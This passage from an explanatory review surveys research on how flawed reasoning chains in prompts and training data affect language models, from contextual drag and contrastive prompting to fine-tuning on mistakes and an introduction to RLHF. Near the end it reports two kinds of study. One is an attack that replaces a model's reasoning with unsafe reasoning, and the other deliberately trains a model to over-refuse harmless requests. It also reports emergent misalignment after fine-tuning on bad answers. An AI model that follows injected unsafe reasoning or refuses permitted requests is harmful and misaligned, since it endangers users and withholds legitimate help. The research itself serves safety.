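The abstract reports drops of about 38% for maths and 40% for coding, relative to each model's starting score. In percentage points, the average loss in maths is 20 after two earlier wrong answers and 22 after a wrong suggestion from the user, but the models differ a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 5 points to its supposed earlier answers and 16 to the user's suggestion, while the other two models lost slightly more to the earlier answers than to the suggestion.

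Accuracy falls further when the prompt repeats a wrong answer more times. Nam and colleagues gave three small open models six sets of multiple-choice questions and inserted randomly chosen wrong options as the earlier answers. Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy was 58.0% with no mistake, 48.1% after one and 37.8% after five. Gemma-2-2B's fell from 41.2% to 24.2% and then to 15.7%. In a test of seven small models on GPQA, 75% to 99% of the wrong answers after ten repetitions were the repeated option, compared with about a third if the models had picked wrong options at random.

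In the maths and multiple-choice tests, the mistake was a wrong answer with no reasoning chain. The pull therefore doesn't depend on persuasive reasoning, and even a random wrong option can produce it.

As a remedy, Nam and colleagues placed wrong answers in the conversation before the question during RLVR, a type of training in which a program rewards correct answers. Small models trained this way scored 43% higher, on average, than models trained with ordinary RLVR when the prompt contained earlier wrong answers, and 60% higher when it contained a wrong suggestion. These percentages are also relative, and some of the starting scores were close to zero.

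One result suggests that RLVR with mistakes taught Gemma-2-2B to avoid answers already in the conversation rather than judge them. With three earlier mistakes in the conversation, the model scored 33.8% on GPQA after this training, compared with 4.0% after ordinary RLVR. But 33.8% is almost exactly what it would get by avoiding the repeated option and guessing among the other three, and it scored only 14.1% when the conversation contained no mistake. A model that avoids whatever answer it sees will also reject correct ones.

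The benefit was also uneven. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models they trained, RLVR with mistakes raised the average on questions about people's thoughts and motives from 47.3% to 65.2%, again with three earlier mistakes in the conversation. The average on science and general knowledge barely changed (58.6% and 58.4%). Nam and colleagues add that the training didn't reliably help models correct themselves over several attempts of their own. Cheng and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model to start afresh once it finds an error, with partial success.

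### Why contrastive prompts can still help

Both studies seem to contradict the gains from contrastive demonstrations, but the two kinds of prompt differ in several ways, which older work on faulty demonstrations helps to separate. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) put irrelevant or inaccurate thoughts into demonstrations without marking them as flawed. Compared with clean demonstrations, irrelevant thoughts lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.4 to 19.8%, and inaccurate ones by 2.2 to 40.4%. Having the model correct itself or taking a vote over several of its answers helped only a little.

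Their remedy requires someone to supply one clean demonstration. The model compares the noisy demonstrations with it and rewrites them to repair the flaws. The method then selects among the rewritten demonstrations, generates several solutions and chooses the final answer by vote.

The table sets out the main conditions in these experiments.

| Flawed text in the prompt | Same question? | Correct chain beside it? | Marked as wrong? | Effect on accuracy |
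|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive demonstrations (Chia and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Higher |
| Noisy demonstrations (Zhou and colleagues) | No | No | No | Lower |
| Unmarked draft (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Usually lower |
| Marked draft (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Usually lower, but by less |
| Earlier answers or suggestions (Nam and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Lower |

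The prompts that helped differ from the harmful ones in more than one column, so a comparison across studies can't show which difference matters. Some of the conditions have been tested within a single study. Cheng and colleagues varied the label while keeping the questions and the source of the drafts the same, and found that it usually reduces the damage without undoing it. (Their marked prompt also forbids copying the answer, so the two changes come together.)

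Model size alone offers little protection against flawed drafts, since Qwen3-32B lost 24 points on the AIME problems and Qwen3-8B lost 25. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less, but they differ from the open models in training as well as in size. The gains from contrastive demonstrations were also much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Strong models thus seem to gain less from flawed chains in demonstrations and, at least in maths, to lose less from flawed drafts.

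Even correct demonstrations may lower the performance of some reasoning models. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance. It advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the format of the answer. This advice doesn't distinguish between correct and flawed chains, but because of it, anyone testing a contrastive prompt on a reasoning model should also test a prompt with no demonstrations.

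Cheng and colleagues' experiment doesn't show what the correct half of a contrastive pair contributes, because its correct drafts contain the answer to the problem being solved, unlike a correct demonstration for another problem. They gave models up to four drafts, varying the mix of correct and wrong ones. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy a lot, although GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B still did poorly on science and code when wrong drafts dominated.

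None of these studies varied whether the flawed chain answers the same question the model is asked, which may be the most important difference. The near miss "40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40" contains numbers that a model can reuse when it answers the ticket question. If the new question is about a coat that costs 80, the model can use only the layout of the solution and perhaps a warning about percentages. This would explain why flawed demonstrations can be harmless or helpful while flawed drafts do harm. It also fits the earlier finding that models copy steps from demonstrations worded much like the new question.

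An experiment could settle this by using one flawed ticket chain in prompts for both the ticket question and the coat question. Each prompt would be tested with and without a correct chain beside the flawed one, and with and without a label, which makes eight versions. Two of these pair the ticket question with its own correct chain, which contains the answer, so only the other six are worth comparing. Until someone runs the experiment, the safest course for a user whose model has failed is to start a new conversation and leave out the failed attempt.

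### Writing down a rule

Leaving the draft out of the prompt wastes whatever was useful in it, so Cheng and colleagues tried having the model filter it. The model first writes a plan without seeing the draft, then keeps only the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the plan, and finally solves the problem with these steps in the prompt. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B scored 43.7% this way, compared with 26.7% when it saw the whole draft without an instruction to check it. Solving the problem from scratch scored higher, at 47.0%, and took one model call instead of three. On one maths competition, however, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with the filtered draft and 80.4% from scratch.

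Another option is to turn the mistake into a general rule and put that in the prompt instead of the flawed chain. Chen and colleagues' CAP-CoT does this with one model in three roles. A solver answers the question, a challenger writes a plausible wrong chain, and a third role compares the two chains and suggests changes to the solver's instructions.

Here is how a cycle might go for the ticket question. The solver writes the correct chain, which ends in 37.5. The challenger begins with one or two of four kinds of error:

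- It can jump over a necessary step or check.
- It can confuse one concept or quantity with another.
- It can hide a gap behind vague wording.
- It can wrap a wrong step in an otherwise fluent explanation.

Suppose it chooses confusion and takes the 25% fall from the original price, which gives 40.

The feedback role breaks both chains into small units, each with a premise, an operation and a conclusion, and matches the units that serve the same purpose. It finds that the chains diverge at the second percentage. The solver got this step right but never stated which price the fall applies to, so it may have been right by luck. The feedback might be "Step 2 should say that the 25% is taken from 50".

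This comment is useful only for tickets that cost 50 after a rise. The next stage therefore discards comments that don't identify a clear weakness, rewrites the rest as general rules, merges duplicates and adds a limited number of rules to the solver's prompt:

> Before you apply a percentage, write down the amount that it is a percentage of.

The feedback role also gives the challenger a new kind of error to try in the next round. For the ticket, the next chain might have correct arithmetic but answer a slightly different question, such as how much the price changed. After three rounds the user keeps only the solver's prompt. For the question about the coat, that prompt would include the rule but neither the ticket nor the wrong answer of 40.

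One of the paper's examples is the equation √(x − 1) = x − 3. The solver squares both sides and gives the answers 2 and 5. For x = 2, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so only 5 is correct. The rule drawn from this mistake is to check every candidate against the original conditions after a step that can introduce false solutions. On its second attempt, the solver makes this check and discards 2.

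To find out which roles matter, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Roles | Accuracy (%) | Mean variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 82.5 | 4.15 |
| Solver and feedback | 83.8 | 3.80 |
| Solver, feedback and challenger | 87.2 | 2.62 |

Chen and colleagues report 78.3% accuracy for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-4o-mini, the default model in their experiments. The full method scores 8.9 points higher on the same problems. Nearly half of that gain, 4.2 points, comes from the solver's initial prompt, which contains no rules yet but already asks for numbered steps, explicit premises and a check of each step. Feedback on the solver's own chain adds 1.3 points, and the flawed chains add another 3.4.

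Something other than the mistakes may also explain the 3.4 points. With the challenger, the feedback role gets two chains instead of one, and a second chain of any kind might help it find weak steps. A fairer test would replace the challenger's flawed chain with another attempt by the solver. The kind of mistake seems to matter little. When Chen and colleagues restricted the challenger to one of the four kinds at the start, accuracy was between 86.5% and 86.9%, whichever kind they chose.

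### Which questions shaped the prompt

A rule is valuable if it works on questions that weren't used to write it. Chen and colleagues don't name a separate set of questions for refining the prompts, and in their worked examples the solver answers the same question again. They withheld the correct answers during refinement and fixed the number of rounds in advance, so they could not choose a prompt by its test score. But if the cycle ran on the test questions, each question may have gone through three rounds of refinement before the final attempt, while ordinary prompting allows only one attempt. The results would then show that a model can improve its answer to a question by looking at mistakes on that same question, but not that a rule learned from one question helps with another.

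The answer also affects the number of model calls. A user can refine a prompt once and reuse it for thousands of new questions, with one call each. If every question needs its own cycle, each one requires calls to a solver, a challenger and a feedback role in each of three rounds. In their cost analysis, Chen and colleagues place the method between ordinary prompting and methods that search through many possible solutions, and attribute the extra tokens to the cycles.

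Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026), in *ContraPrompt*, used separate questions for training, validation and testing. For three of their four main tests, they used 50 questions for training, 50 for validation and 98 to 540 for testing the prompt. For the fourth, on privacy violations in Android app code, they used 100, 100 and 687.

They also get their flawed chains in a simpler way. Claude Haiku 4.5 tries each training question up to three times, and after a failure it receives a short comment, such as a request to think more carefully. Between 20 and 37% of its first failures turn into successes. Each success gives a pair of chains for the same question from the same model, one failed and one successful, and nobody has to invent a mistake. (The method does need correct answers for the training questions, because it scores every attempt.)

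A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both chains and writes a rule with three parts: when it applies, what to do and why. If the first attempt at the ticket question said that the changes cancel and the second worked out the price of 50 first, the rule might be:

> When a question applies several percentages in a row, calculate the new amount after each one, because the next percentage applies to that amount.

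As rules accumulate, many are irrelevant to any given question and can interfere with answering it. ContraPrompt therefore sorts them into a tree. Some rules apply to every question, while others sit on branches that apply only if the question's text meets a condition, such as asking for a yes or no. The percentage rule would appear only for questions with more than one percentage. When all three attempts at a question fail, there is no pair, so the method groups such questions by type of error and looks for a common cause.

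Rishav and colleagues compare the result with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with GEPA, a method that improves prompts by reading attempts one at a time. Each test is scored from 0 to 100 on its own measure.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | GEPA | ContraPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 25.0 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 26.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 63.3 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
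| Privacy violations | 10.1 | 12.2 | 14.4 |

The jump from 26.1 to 88.3 on BIG-Bench Hard is too large to be a gain in reasoning. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scores 78.3 on these tasks with ordinary prompting. More likely, Haiku often gave right answers in a form that the marking program rejected because it accepted only exact matches. GEPA fixed this problem almost as well.

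The same problem affects HotpotQA, where the score depends on how many words the answer shares with the expected one. The sample of rules that Rishav and colleagues print for this test only covers how to phrase the answer, such as omitting "The answer is". Such rules raise the score without teaching the model anything about combining facts. On GPQA, where format matters less, ContraPrompt answered 73 of the 98 questions correctly and GEPA answered 66, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

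Another test gives a better example of a rule with content. In this test, a model assigns one of 139 accounting labels to each number in company reports. One rule distinguishes the amount a company has drawn on a credit line from the maximum it may draw. With 1,000 training questions, ContraPrompt raised accuracy from 67.2% to 74.9%, while GEPA reached 73.0%.

Rishav and colleagues also tested whether the contrast matters. Without the repeated attempts and the pairs, scores fell by an average of 16% relative to the full method. They fell by the same amount when the rule-writing model saw only the final answers in each pair. This suggests that the useful information is in the reasoning steps. In the ticket example, a model that sees only "40" and "37.5" has to guess what went wrong.

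However, the successful attempt also differs from the failed one in that it followed a comment on the failure. Some comments said only that the answer was wrong, but those on partly correct answers identified the type of error. A rule may therefore repeat the comment instead of describing something the model produced without it. Rishav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the attempts without comments.

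Neither study isolates the benefit of replacing the flawed chain with a rule. Chen and colleagues provide the closest comparison: with GPT-4o-mini, CAP-CoT averages 82.7% over six tests and contrastive prompting averages 75.6%. But the two prompts also differ in their basic instructions and in the number of model calls they involve. To isolate the benefit, an experimenter could write a rule from each pair in one set of contrastive pairs, then test the model on new questions with the pairs, the rules and both, keeping the other instructions the same.

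## Fine-tuning on flawed chains that are imitated, labelled or corrected

Flawed chains can also go into the training data instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning makes right and wrong chains alike more probable, so the effect of a flawed chain depends on what the developer puts around it. There are three options for the ticket question:

| Use | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
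| Imitation | The question | 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40. The ticket costs 40. |
| Tag | The question and the word "wrong" | The same flawed chain |
| Correction | The question | 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40. Wait, the fall is 25% of 50, which is 12.5. 50 − 12.5 = 37.5. The ticket costs 37.5. |

### Imitating chains with wrong answers

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to imitate flawed chains worked better on some tests than fine-tuning it to imitate correct ones, even though imitating a flawed chain teaches the misconception directly.

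They had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, solve maths problems, and sorted its chains by whether the final answer matched the answer key. They then fine-tuned smaller and larger "student" models on about 3,600 chains of one kind or the other, for 20 passes through the data. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four maths tests and on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Student | Maths, correct only | Maths, wrong only | General, correct only | General, wrong only |
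|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

In maths, neither kind of chain is consistently better. But on the general tests, the students that imitated wrong-answer chains score 10 to 15 points higher.

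Tian and colleagues argue that correct chains resemble each other, so students overfit to a few patterns, and that the variety of mistakes in wrong chains slows the overfitting. Students trained on wrong chains were less certain of each next token while reasoning, and wrote "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often. The results during training partly fit this account. On MMLU, one of the general tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.0% with correct chains and 62.6% with wrong ones after five passes through the data. After 20 passes, the score with correct chains was still 61.0%, while the score with wrong chains had risen to 73.1%. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the gap was already 14 points after five passes.

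### How many of the wrong chains were flawed

Tian and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro name the main error in each wrong maths chain. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 chains (71%) under "evaluation system", which covers only wrong answers in the key and correct answers that the checking program failed to read. If Gemini was right, only the other 1,061 chains were labelled wrong because of a mistake in the chain itself. The true share is uncertain, because Gemini had to choose a single category for each chain and the paper reports no human check of its choices.

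One chain that really is flawed misreads the scale of a graph of a car journey. The graph's vertical axis has a label every two units, at 40, 80, 120 and 160 miles. The chain counts each unit as 40 miles instead of 20, which gives 320 miles in five hours and a speed of 64 miles per hour, twice the correct one. Every step after the misreading is valid, so a student that imitates this chain mostly practises sound steps.

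A second experiment tests flawed reasoning better because a larger share of its wrong chains contain real errors. The chains were written for MMLU questions, and Gemini put 47% of the wrong ones under logical errors and only 23% under "evaluation system". In maths, students trained on the wrong chains scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on correct ones, though two of the five did slightly worse. On the general tests, all four Qwen students scored higher with correct chains, by 2.3 to 5.0 points. The large advantage of wrong chains did not carry over from the first experiment, though the subject of the questions changed as well as the share of real errors.

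The two sets of maths chains may also differ in ways unrelated to errors. Tian and colleagues matched the sets in size but don't say whether both answer the same questions. Faulty keys and unreadable answers are probably more common for difficult or unusual problems, so the set of wrong chains may contain harder questions.

Some of the gap on the general tests may also come from how students write their answers. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance on a multiple-choice test, so it must often have given answers that the marking program couldn't read. Training on correct maths chains then lowered its MMLU score to 42.0%, while training on wrong ones left it at 62.1%. A fairer experiment would use only questions with a verified key and both a right and a wrong chain, and would count unreadable answers separately.

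Tian and colleagues went on to train on both kinds of chain together. For Qwen2.5-7B, simply mixing the maths chains gave 65.6% on the general tests, almost as much as the wrong chains alone. Their own method, GLOW, gives more weight to examples on which the student has stopped improving. If $\Delta_i$ is the fall in the loss on example $i$ since the previous pass, its weight is

$$w_i = \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta_i)\bigr),$$

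where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, an example whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.2 gets 0.08. GLOW raised the 65.6% to 67.3%, and the maths average from 52.7% to 55.2%. Wrong-answer chains often got the largest weights early in training, but the formula doesn't use the labels at all.

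### Chains that resemble the model's own writing

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason why wrong chains can help: they are easy for a model to learn from. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. People wrote some of the solutions, and Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model of the same family, wrote others. The researchers also had the larger model write deliberately bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in different proportions with its chains that reached the right answer. The accuracies are the highest each model reached during training. The loss at the start shows how improbable the chains were under Gemma-2-2B before training.

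| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17 | 0.86 |
| Model-written, right answer | 23 | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19 | 0.58 |
| 25% deliberately bad | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% deliberately bad | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% deliberately bad | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% deliberately bad | 8 | 0.59 |

Fine-tuning on a model's wrong-answer chains worked slightly better than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people. To test whether style was the reason, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Fine-tuning on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy from 17% to 20%, and from 30% to 37% for the larger Gemma-2-9B. But the base model assigned the paraphrases only slightly higher probability than the originals, so they may have helped for another reason, such as clearer wording.

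The model-written sets all start at nearly the same loss, so closeness to the student's own writing can't explain the differences among them. Within this group, accuracy falls from 23% to 8% as the chains get worse, ending below the student's 12% before training. Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, where right-answer chains gave 36% and wrong-answer chains 16%. But on grade-school problems from GSM8K, wrong-answer chains did slightly better, at 40% against 38%, with only 594 examples of each.

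Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's chains that reached wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten chains that reached right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. This is another case of labels based on the final answer not matching the quality of the reasoning.

Neither study is evidence that models learn from the contrast between right and wrong. During imitation, the student model isn't given labels showing which chains are flawed, so training on a set of wrong-answer chains would be the same even if every chain turned out to be correct. Any benefit must therefore come from something else, such as valid steps, useful habits, a familiar style or a better choice of questions.

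### Tags that mark a chain as right or wrong

The simplest way to add the missing information is to put a tag before each chain and train on both kinds. This is called conditional training, because the model learns the probability of a chain given both the question and the tag. For a question $x$ with a correct chain $y^{+}$ and a flawed chain $y^{-}$, the loss is

$$L = -\log P(y^{+} \mid x, \text{right}) - \log P(y^{-} \mid x, \text{wrong}).$$

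When the model is in use, the developer always adds the tag "right" so that the model writes the kind of chain that followed this tag in training. The two ticket chains share the text "40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50". The next token after this text should be a multiplication sign if the tag is "right" and a minus sign if it is "wrong". The tag has to come before the chain. If it came after, the model would learn to judge chains but have no signal to follow while writing one.

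This loss raises the probability of the correct chain after the tag "right", which only indirectly lowers the probability of the flawed chain after that tag. If the model ignores the tag, it learns to imitate a mixture of right and wrong chains. The model can also learn to associate the tag with a chain's length or authorship instead of its correctness, as it can with the labels on contrastive pairs.

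Tian and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 as examples of tagged training. *Learning from Failure*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, applies it to models that act as agents, and *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, by Tong, Li and colleagues, applies it to reasoning. According to *KSOD* (2025), Tong's group made its training data by giving a model a correct reference and the model's own wrong response, and asking it to correct the error. A developer can test whether tags provide a useful contrast by training a second model on the same chains with randomly assigned tags, since any gain that remains comes from the additional chains.

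### Training on a mistake and its correction

The training text can contain the correction itself instead of a tag. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong chains from several models and had GPT-4 find the wrong step, explain the error, correct it and finish the solution. Fine-tuning on ordinary chains plus these pairs of mistakes and corrections gave better results than fine-tuning on the ordinary chains alone.

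In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) put the mistake and the correction into a single response, like the one in the last row of the ticket table. The flawed part stops at the first wrong step, a short comment explains the error, and a correct solution follows. GPT-4o either repairs the step and continues from there or starts again, often with a different approach. Some of the mistakes came from LLaMA3-8B, one of the models they trained, and GPT-4o wrote others to match the types of error such models tend to make.

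One baseline used almost the same number of solutions, all correct and also written by GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average is over seven maths tests.

| Training data | LLaMA3-8B, MATH | LLaMA3-8B, average | DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH | DeepSeekMath-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 31.8 | 58.3 | 45.5 | 65.2 |
| Mistakes with corrections | 38.3 | 62.4 | 50.6 | 70.1 |

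The two sets have nearly equal numbers of examples, but an example with a mistake, a comment and a solution is probably longer than a solution alone. Another baseline, RefAug, helps to estimate how much the extra text contributes. It adds a second way to solve the problem and a similar problem after each correct solution, with no mistakes. With about 90,000 examples from GPT-4o, RefAug averaged 60.1% on LLaMA3-8B, achieving almost half of the gain. On DeepSeekMath-7B it averaged 63.8%, less than correct solutions alone, so the extra text doesn't explain the gain on that model.

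Flawed chains helped only when Pan and colleagues cut them at the first error. When they left the chains whole, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on MATH dropped from 38.3% to 22.8%, well below the result of training on correct solutions only. The source of the mistakes also mattered, because when they all came from LLaMA3-8B itself, accuracy was 32.1% with the same number of examples, hardly better than training without mistakes.

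In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) kept whole wrong attempts and still got an improvement. Their method, trajectory fusion, samples 16 solutions per problem from a teacher model and joins some of the wrong ones to a correct one. Stock phrases such as "Wait... that doesn't seem right" connect the attempts, without explaining what went wrong. The number of wrong attempts in an example is

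$$k = \min\bigl(k_{\max},\, \lfloor \alpha\, r\, u \rfloor\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that failed, $u$ is the number of different wrong answers, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose four of the 16 attempts at the ticket question fail, three with the answer 40 and one with 30. Then $r = 0.25$ and $u = 2$, and with $\alpha = 2$ the example includes one wrong attempt. The method picks the shortest of the three that end in 40, because that is the most common error.

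The baseline used the same questions and correct chains, so this comparison is cleaner than LEMMA's. With 15,000 examples, fusion raised LLaMA3-8B's average over six tests from 27.9% to 34.0%, and DeepSeekMath-7B's from 45.8% to 48.8%. With 100,000 examples, the gains were 2.5 and 2.0 points. However, the fused examples contain more text and also teach the model to try again, so it may do better simply because it makes another attempt.

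Some evidence suggests that the content of the mistakes matters. Deng and colleagues compared two datasets with the same average number of wrong attempts per example. In one, the attempts ended in different wrong answers, and in the other they repeated the most common wrong answer. LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2% on MATH when fine-tuned on the varied mistakes, with solutions a third shorter, and 40.7% when fine-tuned on the repeated ones.

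Deng and colleagues' choice of short attempts may explain why whole wrong chains did less harm here than in LEMMA, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. In both, the model learns to write the flawed steps. One of Deng and colleagues' published test solutions shows the drawback. Asked to simplify a trigonometric expression, the model fills half a page with a wrong derivation, writes that something isn't right, and then solves the problem in a few lines.

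### Recovering from a flawed start

A developer can avoid teaching the mistake by supplying the flawed steps as fixed text and training only on what comes after them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with reinforcement learning in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, so the model learns from rewards for its own continuations instead of from a written correction. They study safety, so their flawed chains lead toward either a harmful answer or the refusal of a harmless request.

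They first measured how easily a bad start misleads a model. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models and made the other four continue from there. The average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%. In maths, starting from a weaker model's reasoning lowered the four models' scores by between 1 and 7 points. Most of those openings were probably sound, since the weaker model solves 78% of the problems. This is the effect that Cheng and colleagues call contextual drag, except that here the flawed reasoning is inside the model's own chain.

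Their training method, RECAP, used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. Half of the 2,000 requests came with a flawed start to the reasoning, up to 500 words long. For harmful requests, a weakly aligned model wrote five candidates, and the researchers kept one that a safety classifier judged unsafe. For harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, the start came from a model they had trained to refuse too much.

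The policy writes 16 responses to each request, and other models score the final answers for safety or helpfulness. If $R_i$ is the score of response $i$, training raises or lowers the probability of its tokens according to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

so responses that score above the group's average become more probable. The flawed start is left out of this calculation. In a ticket version, the model would receive "40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40" as the start of its own chain and get a reward for still reaching 37.5, without ever learning to write "50 − 10". Peng and colleagues did not give flawed starts to maths problems, though.

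The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests. The first four rows give the percentage of answers judged safe (or helpful, for harmless requests), and the last row gives accuracy.

| Test | Llama-8B, before | Ordinary | RECAP | Qwen-14B, before | Ordinary | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with a flawed start | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
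| Disguised harmful requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The largest gain over ordinary training is on flawed starts, which the model was trained on. The gain on disguised requests is more impressive, because these tests contained no flawed start. When Llama-8B was given a flawed start, supervised fine-tuning on the same requests scored 57.5%, much worse than either kind of reinforcement learning. The maths gains are small, and they aren't evidence about flawed maths chains because the maths problems had no flawed starts.

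When an attacker replaced its entire chain with unsafe reasoning, Llama-8B trained with RECAP still gave a safe answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. Restarting the same flawed reasoning three times in a row lowered RECAP's figure only to 97.4%. The RECAP model reconsidered its own reasoning in 74.2% of its answers to the disguised requests, and the ordinary model in 43.9%. Three people rated 250 answers and judged 92.8% of the RECAP model's to be safe, compared with 82.0% of the ordinary model's, so the benefit doesn't depend on an automatic judge.

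Peng and colleagues also tested whether the starts have to be flawed. Sound starts gave worse results than no starts, which is the best evidence in any of these studies that the flaw itself matters. The researchers suggest that a model can follow a sound start to a good answer without learning to correct anything. The training method may add to this effect because it discards a request when all 16 responses score well, which a sound start makes more likely. The two kinds of start also came from different sources, so they may have differed in style.

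The model was less safe when every harmful request had a flawed start than when an intermediate share did, because it never practised beginning safely by itself. Starts of 700 words did worse than starts of 500. Peng and colleagues consider it an open problem which flawed chains would make good starts for maths, since many different routes lead to right and wrong answers.

### Effects beyond the task

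Training a model to imitate bad answers that are not labelled as bad can change how it behaves on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including maths, science, health and law. Each dataset made the model give misaligned answers to questions outside that dataset's subject. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

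The effect also occurs in small open models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a judge rated more than 95% of OLMo 3 7B's answers as aligned before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, a substantial share of the model's answers were misaligned. With the career advice, misaligned answers were most frequent on questions about safety and harm, but they also appeared on questions about the model's views and about everyday relationships.

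These answers were deliberately wrong, whereas most of the chains that Tian and colleagues used were genuine attempts at a correct answer, and many were correct. Training on unintended mistakes may be less harmful, but accuracy tests like theirs would not detect a change in behaviour.

Marking the bad examples may reduce the risk. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the control in the original experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models on code with security holes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This is encouraging for tags and corrections, although stating a purpose for bad code is not the same as putting the word "wrong" before a reasoning chain. The 2026 paper adds that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects makes the misalignment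 stronger. Developers who collect mistakes from many subjects should therefore also test the trained model on questions unrelated to the task.

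## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A person can choose between two results without being able to write the correction that fine-tuning on corrected chains requires. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the policy to get high scores from it. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From robots to chatbots

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested learning a reward from human comparisons on simulated robots and Atari video games. A person watched two one- or two-second clips of an agent and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Each judgement took three to five seconds. The reward model and the agent trained at the same time, so people kept judging clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

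With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true rewards. The Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons the agent couldn't beat the first level of Q\*bert. The method also worked for a task with no ready-made reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do one backflip after another.

Ouyang and colleagues used the same idea to make GPT-3 follow instructions:

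1. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and the developers fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. The result is the starting model.
2. For each prompt in a larger set, a contractor ranks between four and nine responses, most of them from the starting model. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. The developers fit a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these pairs.
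4. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model. It answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable.

In the last step, the policy doesn't simply maximize the score $r(x, y)$. It maximizes the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a number that the developer chooses. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the policy has moved. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that people actually compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

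Contractors preferred responses from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the trained model also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its responses to the original's 85% of the time.

### Turning choices into scores

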